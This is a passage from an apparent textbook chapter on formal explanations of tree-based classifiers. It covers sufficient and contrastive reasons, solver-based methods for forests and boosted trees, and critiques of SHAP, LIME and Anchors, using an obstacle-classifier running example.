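The person who wants the explanation chooses δ, and δ = 1 gives the strict guarantee. For example, a pedestrian on a crosswalk has "yes" for all three features, and her strict reasons are {C, U} and {C, W}. With only C ("near a crosswalk") fixed, three of the four combinations of U and W give "person", so C alone is a sufficient reason at δ = 0.75.

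This flexibility makes the computation much harder, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. With nothing fixed, five of the eight combinations in the obstacle tree give "other", a probability of 62.5%. Fixing the woman's upright outline reduces it to 50%. Testing conditions one at a time is therefore no longer reliable. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a tree with three features in which dropping any one condition takes the probability below 62.5%, but dropping all three makes it exactly 62.5%. If the required probability is 62.5%, the step-by-step procedure would keep all three conditions even though none is needed.

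Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no algorithm is fast on every tree at finding a δ-sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. The simple procedure quickly finds a strict reason of this kind. Finding the shortest reason is hard whether the reason is strict or δ-sufficient. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that a program can quickly find the shortest strict reason for a linear model's decision, so trees are harder to explain in this respect.

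Even an approximately shortest reason is hard to find in the worst case. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that no fast algorithm can always distinguish between two situations for a tree with n features and any small number ε (epsilon), under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. In the first, at most n^ε features are enough to preserve the label with probability 1 − ε. In the second, no set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it even with probability ε. For example, with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, ten features give 75% in the first situation, while no set smaller than 9,990 gives even 25% in the second.

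These results are about the worst trees, and ordinary trees are often easier. Audemard and colleagues used standard constraint solvers to find the shortest strict reasons in practice, and Arenas and colleagues solved practical cases of the relaxed problem in a similar way. Arenas and colleagues also identify kinds of tree that allow a fast algorithm. One kind is the monotone tree, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a positive label into a negative one. For these trees, a program can quickly find a δ-sufficient reason from which no features can be dropped. The obstacle tree is monotone, because gaining an outline, a walking pace or a crosswalk never turns a "person" into "other".

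Averaging over all instances also makes the problem easier. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the average probability that the label stays the same. In the obstacle tree, fixing U raises this average from about 53% to 56%, even though it lowers the probability for the woman. Testing features one at a time works again, but the result describes the whole tree and does not explain her label.

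### Combinations that cannot occur

All these calculations treat every combination of feature values as possible, and the simplest form of the relaxed version also treats them as equally likely. Real features are rarely independent. The 62.5% for the obstacle tree, for example, does not measure how often the tree would label an object on a real road "other".

Suppose every object had either both an upright outline and a walking pace, or neither. For the box, "no upright outline" would then be a sufficient reason by itself, since it would rule out walking pace too. The contrastive explanations {C, U} and {C, W} would both fail, because each would give the box one property without the other, and {C, U, W} would be the only contrastive explanation. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports the same pattern in its experiments, where background knowledge made sufficient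 reasons substantially shorter and contrastive explanations longer.

A strict sufficient reason, such as the woman's, covers every combination, so it remains true even if some combinations turn out to be impossible. At worst, it is longer than it needs to be. A contrastive explanation, however, may depend entirely on an object that cannot exist, and a δ-sufficient reason may have the wrong probability.

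Ignoring the links between features can also produce more reasons than necessary. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) addresses this by comparing the coverage of each reason, the set of instances it explains. If an upright outline and walking pace always occurred together, "no upright outline" and "not at walking pace" would cover the same objects, and one of them would be superfluous. Izza and colleagues show that their method for trees can include simple if-then rules with little extra computation. Knowing the rules is harder. If developers infer them from past data, they may declare a combination impossible because nobody has recorded it, and in a safety-critical system that rare combination may be the one that matters.

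### The shortest reason and the clearest one

A longer reason can be easier to understand than a shorter one, although researchers in this field generally assume the opposite. The shortest reason for classifying the box as not a person is "not near a crosswalk", but most people would find "it has no upright outline and isn't moving at walking pace" a better explanation. The longer reason also comes from the path of tests the tree applied to the box. To explain a decision, Izza and colleagues keep only reasons that come from the path, because other reasons can be valid but give little insight.

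A reason can also be short but too specific. Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* describes a tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI) to answer yes or no, and a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The usual kind of reason, stated in the tree's own intervals, is that the patient is at least 40 and has a BMI from 27 up to 30. A more general method finds that being at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27 is enough for the same answer. This reason also has two conditions, but the patient learns much more from it about who else would get that answer.

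Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, in *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, propose choosing between equally short reasons by letting users give each feature a weight and selecting the reason with the highest total. For example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 a year and has failed to repay an earlier loan. There are three sufficient reasons for the refusal, each made up of the unpaid loan and two of the other three facts. The banker prefers the reason that leaves out age, because the applicant cannot change it, and so gives age the lowest weight. Bounia and colleagues had no data on the preferences of real users, so their work shows how to apply a preference but not which reasons people understand best.

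The banker's choice hides the role of age, which is in two of the three reasons. An applicant who receives only the third would never learn that the tree uses age, the fact she most needs if she suspects discrimination. The unpaid loan is in all three reasons, so by duality it is a contrastive explanation by itself. Had she repaid the loan, the tree could have approved her application. An explanation that gives the preferred reason, marks the necessary conditions and lists every relevant feature would take only a few more lines, and would make it much harder to hide an awkward fact by giving a true but incomplete reason.

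## Explaining forests and boosted trees

A single tree labels an object by sending it down one path, and that path contains a sufficient reason for the label. In a forest, the object follows a separate path in each tree, and the label depends on the trees' votes. Three small trees show why reading the paths no longer works. They use the same features as before: C (near a crosswalk), U (upright outline) and W (walking pace).

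- Tree 1 votes "person" if C and U are both yes.
- Tree 2 votes "person" if C and W are both yes.
- Tree 3 votes "person" if U and W are both yes.

An object needs two votes to get the label "person". Any two of these trees together require all three features, so the forest labels an object "person" only if C, U and W are all yes. No single tree contains this rule, so someone who read the trees one at a time would conclude that two features are enough.

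### Counting the votes

The man in a wheelchair, crossing at walking pace away from a crosswalk, has the values C = no, U = no and W = yes. These are the votes he gets, and the votes he would get if his features changed:

| Change | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | other | other | other | other |
| C becomes yes | other | person | other | other |
| U becomes yes | other | other | person | other |
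| C and U become yes | person | person | person | person |

The only contrastive explanation is changing both C and U, since neither change is enough alone and his pace already has the value that "person" requires. The two sufficient reasons for "other" are that C is "no" and that U is "no". If C stays "no", trees 1 and 2 vote "other" whatever the other features are, and if U stays "no", trees 1 and 3 do.

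His paths do not show this. Suppose trees 1 and 2 test C first and tree 3 tests W first. His path is "not near a crosswalk" in the first two trees and "walking pace, no upright outline" in the third. Together the paths list all three of his features, although one of them alone is enough to guarantee the label. In a forest of 100 trees, the paths could easily list almost every feature in the model.

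A single sufficient reason can also mislead. An engineer who saw only the reason "not near a crosswalk" might expect the forest to label this man a "person" if he were on one. The original obstacle tree would have done so, but the forest would not. The contrastive explanation corrects the engineer's mistake.

### Why forests are harder to check

For one tree, a program can check a sufficient reason by visiting each leaf at most once. To refute a reason for a forest, the program has to find one object that changes the majority. It can't just find leaves with a different label in most of the trees, because those leaves may have conflicting conditions. For example, if one tree votes "person" only near a crosswalk and another only away from one, no object can get both votes. A forest of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one leaf per tree, a number with 121 digits.

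Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, classify the difficulty of several such questions. Checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a single tree, meaning the time grows moderately with the tree's size. For a forest, the problem is coNP-complete. One counterexample proves a reason wrong, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the forest. But no known algorithm can always establish quickly that there is no counterexample, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

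The difficulty arises because a forest can represent a complicated logical rule. A rule with n alternatives, such as "P and Q, or R and S, or ...", can be turned into a forest with one small tree for each alternative, which votes yes if its conditions hold, and n − 1 trees that always vote yes. The forest has 2n − 1 trees and needs n votes to answer yes, so one true alternative is enough. Deciding whether such a rule is true for every possible object is coNP-complete, so deciding whether the forest always answers yes is at least as hard. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) also uses a translation from logical formulas to show that explaining forests is hard.

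Limiting the number of trees makes the problem easy, but limiting their size does not, because the trees in this construction can be tiny. Three trees with 16 leaves each have only 4,096 combinations of leaves, so a program can try them all, but ten such trees have about a trillion. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. They did not study how using fewer, deeper trees would affect accuracy, so developers would need to measure that first.

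### Handing the question to a solver

These results describe the worst cases, but programs called SAT solvers can often handle the cases that arise in practice. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. It tries a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records which choices led to the contradiction, which can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

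To use a solver on the three-tree forest, a program writes the trees and the vote as constraints. Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are "yes" when the corresponding tree votes "person":

- v₁ is yes exactly when C and U are yes.
- v₂ is yes exactly when C and W are yes.
- v₃ is yes exactly when U and W are yes.
- At least two of v₁, v₂ and v₃ are yes.

The last constraint describes the opposite of the label to be explained, so any solution is a counterexample. The program then fixes all the man's features and tries to free them one by one:

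1. Free C, keeping U = no and W = yes. Trees 1 and 3 must vote "other", so two "person" votes are impossible. C stays free.
2. Free U as well, keeping only W = yes. The solver finds a counterexample with C and U both yes, so the program fixes U again.
3. Free W, keeping only U = no. Trees 1 and 3 still vote "other", so W stays free.

The result is the sufficient reason "no upright outline". If the program had freed U first, it would have found "not near a crosswalk" instead. The removal procedure is the same as for a single tree, except that the solver searches for a different label. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, the number of questions for the solver grows only in proportion to the number of features. Any one question may still take a long time to answer.

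The program can replace a numerical feature with intervals. If the trees compare speed only with 3 and 8 km/h, they cannot distinguish 4 km/h from 7, so three intervals are enough. A feature with several intervals or categories then becomes several yes/no variables, with further constraints to ensure that exactly one is true. In the standard translation, a feature with 20 values needs 190 constraints just to prevent any two from being true together. *Dsat* (Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche, 2026) shows that this translation can also cause a solver to miss simple deductions, and presents a solver that handles features with many values directly.

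Marques-Silva argues in *Trustable Explainable AI* that high-stakes uses need guarantees of this kind because many other explanation methods can give wrong results. But the guarantee depends on translating the forest correctly into constraints. Engineers can test the translation by running the real forest on the solver's counterexamples and on random objects that match the reason the solver returns.

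### Majoritary reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard and colleagues, 2021) avoids the hard question by defining a majoritary reason. This is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the label in more than half of the trees, each taken separately, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that majority. A program can test a set by checking each tree by itself, as in the previous section, and counting how many pass. This needs no solver, and the time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

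A majoritary reason always guarantees the forest's label, because the trees that pass are enough to win the vote. But it can contain features that the guarantee doesn't need. Suppose that another forest has these three trees:

- The first votes "person" if the outline is upright.
- The second votes "person" if the object is near a crosswalk.
- The third votes "person" if the object is not near a crosswalk.

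Exactly one of the last two trees votes "person" for any object, so the first tree always decides the label. The woman with the bicycle is labeled "person", and her sufficient reason is "upright outline". That condition guarantees only the first tree's vote, so her majoritary reason is "upright outline, not near a crosswalk". The second condition has no effect on the label, but a majoritary reason must guarantee votes from the same majority of trees in every case, even though either of the last two trees can supply the second vote.

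A majoritary reason is therefore safe to use as a guarantee, but not as evidence that every feature in it mattered. When it is important to know which features were needed, a program can start from the majoritary reason and use a solver to remove the others. This leaves fewer features to test than starting from the whole instance.

### When scores replace votes

Boosted trees add up scores instead of counting votes. Each leaf carries a number, and the sign of the total determines the label. A small invented example has three trees and labels an object "person" if the total is above zero:

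| Tree | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright outline? | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | Near a crosswalk? | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | Near a crosswalk? | −1 | +1 |

The third tree partly reverses the second. This is common in boosting, where the training program adds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The woman with the bicycle scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so she gets the label "person".

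To check whether "upright outline" is a sufficient reason, the program has to find the lowest total that any object with an upright outline can get. Such an object scores 3 near a crosswalk and 1 elsewhere. The lowest total is 1, which is above zero, so the reason is sufficient.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes how to use a solver to check whether a reason is sufficient. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then rule that gives the tree's score, and a further constraint requires the total score to fall on the other side of zero. If the solver finds no solution, the reason is sufficient. Another approach uses the leaf scores as weights in a MaxSAT solver, which finds the worst case directly by looking for the solution with the greatest total weight.

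Boosted trees have a shortcut that resembles majoritary reasons. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, call the result a tree-specific explanation. The shortcut takes the worst score from each tree separately and adds them up. For an upright outline this gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which assumes that the object is both near a crosswalk and away from one. The shortcut therefore can't confirm the shorter reason, "upright outline", and returns "upright outline, not near a crosswalk" for the woman. A reader might conclude that being away from a crosswalk helped her get the label "person", but it lowered her score from 3 to 1. Feature-scoring methods such as TreeSHAP can show the direction of an effect, but they don't guarantee the label.

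The worst-case total also shows how firmly a reason supports the label. Boosted-tree programs usually convert the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence in "person" = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A pedestrian with an upright outline on a crosswalk scores 3, or 95% confidence. Her sufficient reason is "upright outline", but the same reason covers the woman with the bicycle, whom the model classifies with only 73% confidence. Chagas and colleagues let the user set the minimum confidence a reason must guarantee. If the user asks for 90%, the pedestrian's reason becomes "upright outline, near a crosswalk". In their experiments, ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance, and the stronger reasons were only modestly longer. The extra condition seems well worth having for an obstacle classifier, since an operator who sees a valid reason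 may otherwise assume that the model is equally sure of every object the reason covers.

### How large a model solvers can explain

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) timed a MaxSAT solver on boosted trees for 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The models had 50 trees per category, each at most three or four questions deep. On a laptop, the solver found a sufficient reason for all 3,755 predictions, taking a median of 0.27 seconds and a mean of 1.53 seconds. The reasons had a median of eight features. Contrastive explanations took a median of 0.18 seconds.

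Listing every closest counterexample was much slower. It exceeded the five-minute limit for 428 predictions, about one in nine, and some of the completed lists had thousands of entries. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a faster alternative, a contrastive explanation that also lists the features that must stay the same for the change to work. For the man in the wheelchair under the three-tree forest, the explanation would be that gaining an upright outline and a crosswalk changes his label to "person" as long as he keeps moving at walking pace. Finding such an explanation took a median of half a second.

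Takemura and colleagues tested larger models, with 100 trees and a maximum depth of six, on 20 datasets. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies them. This makes it easier to add a user's preferences or ask for all the explanations at once. They compared it with PyXAI, which relies on SAT solvers, and gave each program 100 seconds per instance. The figures are the percentages of instances completed:

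| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason, forest | 100 | 57.7 |
| One majoritary reason, forest | 100 | 98.7 |
| One contrastive explanation, forest | 60.8 | 100 |
| All contrastive explanations, forest | 42.6 | 6.4 |
| All majoritary reasons, forest | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| One tree-specific explanation, boosted trees | 100 | 20.8 |

Neither program was best at everything, and both usually failed to list all the explanations of a forest's decision because there can be too many. On the COMPAS data, the instances for which answer set programming finished had about 22,000 majoritary reasons on average. The other main problem with answer set programming was memory, because the solver first writes out every combination that the rules allow.

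Another approach does most of the computation once, before anyone asks for an explanation. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) turn a forest into one logical circuit per category. They pass the trees' votes through a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts the yes votes first. With three trees, the second output is yes exactly when at least two trees voted yes. For the obstacle forest, that output simplifies to "C and U and W", the rule that no single tree contains.

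These circuits are quick to build. Even with 1,000 trees of depth four, the slowest of 19 datasets took 324 seconds. Listing the reasons quickly requires a more elaborate kind of circuit, which takes much more computation to build. For forests of 9 to 100 trees, building one took between half a second and 53 minutes per category. The number of trees did not reliably predict the time, since the slowest forest had only 25 trees while several with 100 took a few seconds or less.

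Once the circuit existed, listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than a second on average for 15 of the 19 datasets. The slowest was a radar dataset with 34 features, which averaged 77 seconds and 761 reasons per decision. Ji and Darwiche also used the circuits to find the smallest number of features that would have to change to alter each label, which averaged below two for every dataset. Some of those changes may be impossible in reality, but the result gives reason not to assume that a large vote makes a decision stable.

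So programs can now find an exact sufficient reason for a random forest of 100 trees with a depth of six, or for boosted trees with 50 trees per category and a depth of three or four. They are fast enough for explaining a loan refusal or investigating an accident, but not for explaining every label while a vehicle is moving. Many production models are within these sizes, but the largest are not. A forest of 100 trees with a depth of six contains at most 6,300 questions. HART, the Durham police's forest, had about 700 times as many, and none of these experiments shows that a solver could explain its decisions. Developers who need exact explanations should limit the size of the forest before training it, and measure how much accuracy this loses.

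## Scoring how much each feature contributed

A sufficient reason doesn't rank its features, and a solver may take too long to find one for a forest as large as HART. Feature attribution avoids both problems by giving each feature a score for how much it contributed to the decision. The best-known scores are SHAP scores, which use a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

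### The Shapley value

In the formula, the features are the members of the group and the classifier's output is what they win. For the obstacle tree, let "person" count as 1 and "other" as 0. For a set of features S, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is:

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

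The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i also becomes known. The score is therefore the average change that feature i makes over all possible orders.

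The woman with the bicycle has C = no, U = yes and W = yes. If all eight combinations of answers are equally likely, the average outputs are:

- 3/8 with nothing fixed, because three of the eight combinations get "person"
- 1/2 with U, W or both fixed, because the label then depends only on the crosswalk
- 0 with C fixed, alone or with other features

The three features have six possible orders:

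| Order | Change from C | Change from U | Change from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, U, W | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, W, U | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| U, C, W | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| U, W, C | −1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| W, C, U | −1/2 | 0 | +1/8 |
| W, U, C | −1/2 | 0 | +1/8 |
| **Average (score)** | **−11/24** | **+1/24** | **+1/24** |

The scores add up to −3/8, which is the classifier's output for her (0) minus the average output (3/8). Being away from a crosswalk pushed the output strongly towards "other", while her outline and pace pushed it slightly towards "person".

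Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give the main argument for this formula in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Among scores that add up to the output in this way, only Shapley's are consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. An older method for trees considers only the order of the questions on the instance's path. In the obstacle tree, the question about the woman's outline comes before the one about the crosswalk, so this method would give U +1/8, C −1/2 and W 0. A method that uses a single order can lower a feature's score even when the feature's effect in the model has grown.

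Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the credit in a simple medical model. A patient with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80, compared with an average of 20. The most common answer was to split the 60-point difference equally between the two symptoms, as the Shapley formula does.

### TreeSHAP

Using the formula directly means computing an average for every set of features, and a model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ sets. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes the scores for a tree without listing the sets.

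The program starts at the top of the tree with all the sets together. At a question about U, for example, the sets that contain U follow only the branch that matches the instance. The other sets divide between both branches, in proportion to the training examples that went each way. As it descends, the program tracks the share of sets that has reached the current point. It tracks each size of set separately because the weight in the formula depends on the size. At each leaf, it uses these shares to calculate how much the leaf adds to the score of every feature on the path.

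For T trees with at most L leaves each, M features and a maximum depth of D, this reduces the number of steps from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D². With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. In 2018, the program took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction by 1,000 such trees.

When a classifier adds up the outputs of several trees, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in each tree. The three boosted trees in the previous section gave the woman a total of 1. If half of all objects have an upright outline and half are near a crosswalk, the average total is −0.5. Her outline then scores +2.5 and her distance from a crosswalk −1, which together account for the difference of 1.5. In a random forest, however, the scores explain the share of trees that voted for a category, not the majority decision, so a feature can score highly by changing votes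 that don't affect the result.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of TreeSHAP. The default version averages out unknown features by following both branches, as explained above. The other treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from other objects, regardless of the known features' values. More generally, a score can average over objects that resemble the instance on the known features or over all objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two averages agree only when the features are independent.

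Suppose that the training data for the obstacle tree contain 200 objects. Of the 100 with an upright outline, 90 move at walking pace, and of the 100 without one, only 10 do. Half of each group is near a crosswalk. These are the scores for the cardboard box, which has "no" for all three features:

| Version | C | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.142 | −0.117 | −0.017 |
| Independent features | −0.175 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

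The default version gives the outline a score seven times that of the pace, even though the two features play the same role in the classifier's rule, "C and (U or W)", and in the data. The scores differ only because the tree tests U first.

The independent version avoids this fault, but it averages over combinations that may never occur. If an upright outline and walking pace always occurred together, the rule "C and U" would give every real object the same label as the original rule. The independent version would still give the woman's pace a score of 1/12 under the original rule and 0 under "C and U". Anyone who reports SHAP scores should therefore state which version they used and which data they averaged over.

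### LIME and Anchors

LIME and Anchors are two other popular methods. They work for any classifier, because they only need to run it and observe the output.

LIME makes many altered copies of the instance, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to closer copies. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on how close a copy must be to count. If all eight combinations count equally, the woman's scores are −0.75 for C and +0.25 each for U and W. If only copies that differ from her in at most one feature count, C scores −1 and U and W each score 0.

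Anchors searches for a rule that the instance satisfies, such as "not near a crosswalk". The rule's precision is the share of objects satisfying it that get the same label as the instance, and its coverage is the share of all objects that satisfy it. For the woman, this rule has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. The rule resembles a δ-sufficient reason, with precision in place of δ. But Anchors estimates precision from a sample, so it may miss a rare exception that a solver would find.

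### Can an irrelevant feature have a high score?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exactly computed SHAP scores can mislead people. Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. Its rule could describe an alarm that sounds if it is not muted and exactly one of its three sensors has detected smoke. Suppose the alarm is not muted and no sensor has detected smoke, so it is silent.

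The only sufficient reason for the silence is that none of the three sensors has detected smoke. The mute setting is not part of that reason, so it is irrelevant to the decision. But its SHAP score of 0.1719 is the largest in absolute terms, since each sensor scores −0.1198.

The alarm sounds for 3 of the 16 combinations of features. If it is not muted, it sounds for 3 of the remaining 8, so knowing that it is not muted doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

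To find out how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 instances. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because one instance is enough for a function to count. The results imply that the problem affects at most about 10% of all instances. An irrelevant feature had the highest score of all in 1.90% of the functions.

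Part of the problem is that these rankings ignore the sign of each score. The mute setting pushes towards sounding and the sensors push towards silence, so a careful reader might not see the mute setting as a cause of the silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the mute setting plays no part in keeping or changing the output. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, though these are only 11.65% of the total. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that misleading cases exist for any number of features above two or three. These cases are therefore not confined to tiny examples, but the proof does not show how often they occur in models that people use.

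*Explainability is Not a Game*, a later version of the critique, gives an example where the only feature that matters gets a score of exactly 0. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. It predicts one for every honors student. Among the other students, it predicts zero for those who don't study arts and four or seven for those who do, depending on whether they come from an urban home.

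For an honors science student from an urban home, honors status alone guarantees a prediction of one. Revealing it first lowers the average prediction from about 1.4 to 1, but revealing it after her subject raises the average from 0.5 to 1. Over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, the changes cancel out. If the predictions for the arts students were two and three instead of four and seven, her honors status would have the highest score, although nothing about her own prediction would have changed.

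### What the scores measure

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a defence of SHAP based on its use in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations the original paper had received by May 2025. They reply, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigor. The defence also does not refute the counterexamples.

A better defence is that a Shapley value measures a feature's average effect as the other features become known, whereas a sufficient reason identifies what guaranteed the label. The woman's outline and pace are logically irrelevant, but the share of objects labeled "person" rises from 3/8 overall to 1/2 among those with an upright outline. The score of +1/24 correctly reflects that effect.

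Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider this kind of objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They accept that two measures of importance may be impossible to compare, but insist that an irrelevant feature should count as unimportant. They prove that the smallest set of changes that alters a label never involves an irrelevant feature. The proof shows that irrelevant features don't matter to someone who wants to know how to change the label, but it doesn't show that an average effect is meaningless.

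The choice therefore depends on what the reader wants to do. The woman's positive scores could help an engineer notice that two of the three features pointed towards "person" and that the crosswalk overrode them. But an engineer who treated those scores as a list of things to fix would wrongly try to fix the outline detector. Her path through the tree can lead to the same mistake. The name "feature importance" encourages it because the name leaves out what the features are important for.

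### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes keeping Shapley's formula but changing what it averages. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the label and 0 if they don't. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

For the woman, C scores 1 and the other features score 0, since fixing C is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee her label. For the box, whose sufficient reasons are {C} and {U, W}, C scores 2/3 and U and W score 1/6 each, because fixing C alone guarantees the label, while fixing U or W without C guarantees it only if the other is fixed too. For the silent alarm, each sensor scores 1/3 and the mute setting scores 0.

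These scores have no direction, so they can't show that the woman's outline counted in favor of "person". No known algorithm computes them exactly in polynomial time, so a program called nuSHAP estimates them from random orders of the features. For complex models, nuSHAP tests only a sample of objects to check whether a set of features guarantees the label. It would miss a rare counterexample outside the sample, so its result is weaker than a sufficient reason from a solver.

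Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and the standard SHAP program on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the simplest datasets but fair for several others.

### How often methods disagree

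Even for the woman's label, the methods give different scores:

| Method | C | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.46 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Older method, using only the order on the path | −0.50 | +0.13 | 0 |
| LIME, all combinations | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| LIME, closest combinations only | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected scores (no direction) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They all put C first, but they disagree about whether her outline and pace contributed anything. With more features, they also disagree about the order. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

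Much of this disagreement comes from choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as a missing feature, which objects count as nearby, and what the method compares the instance with. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes such assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. Disagreement also lets a model's owner choose explanations that look harmless.

### When an explanation is informative

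Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the root of these problems is how little information a single explanation contains, not bad methods. One explanation is too little to support reliable conclusions about a model that could be arbitrarily complicated. They make this precise by asking which models an explanation lets a reader rule out.

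With three yes/no features, for example, there are 256 possible rules for labeling the eight combinations. Learning that the woman's label is "other" rules out half of them, leaving 128. Also learning that "not near a crosswalk" is a sufficient reason leaves only 15. The four combinations away from a crosswalk must all be "other". The remaining four can have any labels except all "other", because then every combination would be "other" and the reason would need no conditions.

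The theorems concern tables with numerical features, where there are infinitely many possible models. Günther and colleagues start with the class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Within this class, they compare the models that fit the prediction with those that fit both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation is informative if there is an above-zero chance of drawing a random sample of other objects for which the second group can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the first. An explanation that fails this test adds nothing to what the prediction already showed about how the model treats any finite set of other objects.

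Here a gradient is the slope of the model's score at the instance, and a counterfactual is an altered version of the instance with a different label:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a limit on steepness | Smooth functions with limits on both steepness and curvature |
| SHAP scores | Trees of any depth, and sums of one such tree per feature | Trees with a depth limit |
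| Anchors with less than 100% precision | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchors with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, and smooth functions | Trees with a depth limit |
| Counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest | | Trees of any depth, and smooth functions |

SHAP scores fail for deep trees because they depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for objects that share at least one exact feature value with the instance. A tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each of the other objects in a sample and give that leaf any output without changing the SHAP scores. A tree with a depth of at most three has at most eight leaves. If fitting the sample uses all of them, none are left for adjusting the scores, so the scores limit which outputs are possible.

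Gradients fail for a similar reason. A tiny ripple in the model can give it any slope at the instance without affecting its output elsewhere. A limit on steepness alone does not prevent this, because a ripple can be very small without being steep. If curvature is also limited, the slope must stay roughly the same near the instance. For counterfactuals, a limit on steepness is enough if the explanation also reports the model's score for the altered instance. If that score is well past the threshold, a small change to the altered instance cannot bring it back across, so nearby objects must get the same label.

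An anchor with 100% precision is informative for any model because it fixes the label for a whole region. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest also fixes the label for a region, since everything closer to the instance must share the instance's label. The exact methods in the two previous sections have the advantage of providing such guarantees. Most programs that search for counterfactuals don't guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

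Günther and colleagues prove that methods that fail with one explanation also fail with any finite number, as long as the anchors don't overlap. For trees of any depth, a thousand SHAP explanations still don't rule out any pattern of outputs on other objects.

The theorems are about what a reader can conclude with certainty. A developer who knows that real models rarely contain such strange leaves or ripples may still learn something from SHAP scores, and Günther and colleagues accept their use for exploring data and finding bugs. The positive results are also weaker than they may sound. Every real tree has a maximum depth, but the limit helps only readers who know it. Even then, the theorems show only that an explanation rules something out, not how much. A limit of 50 questions satisfies the theorem but allows a tree with about 10¹⁵ leaves.

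### Explanation cards

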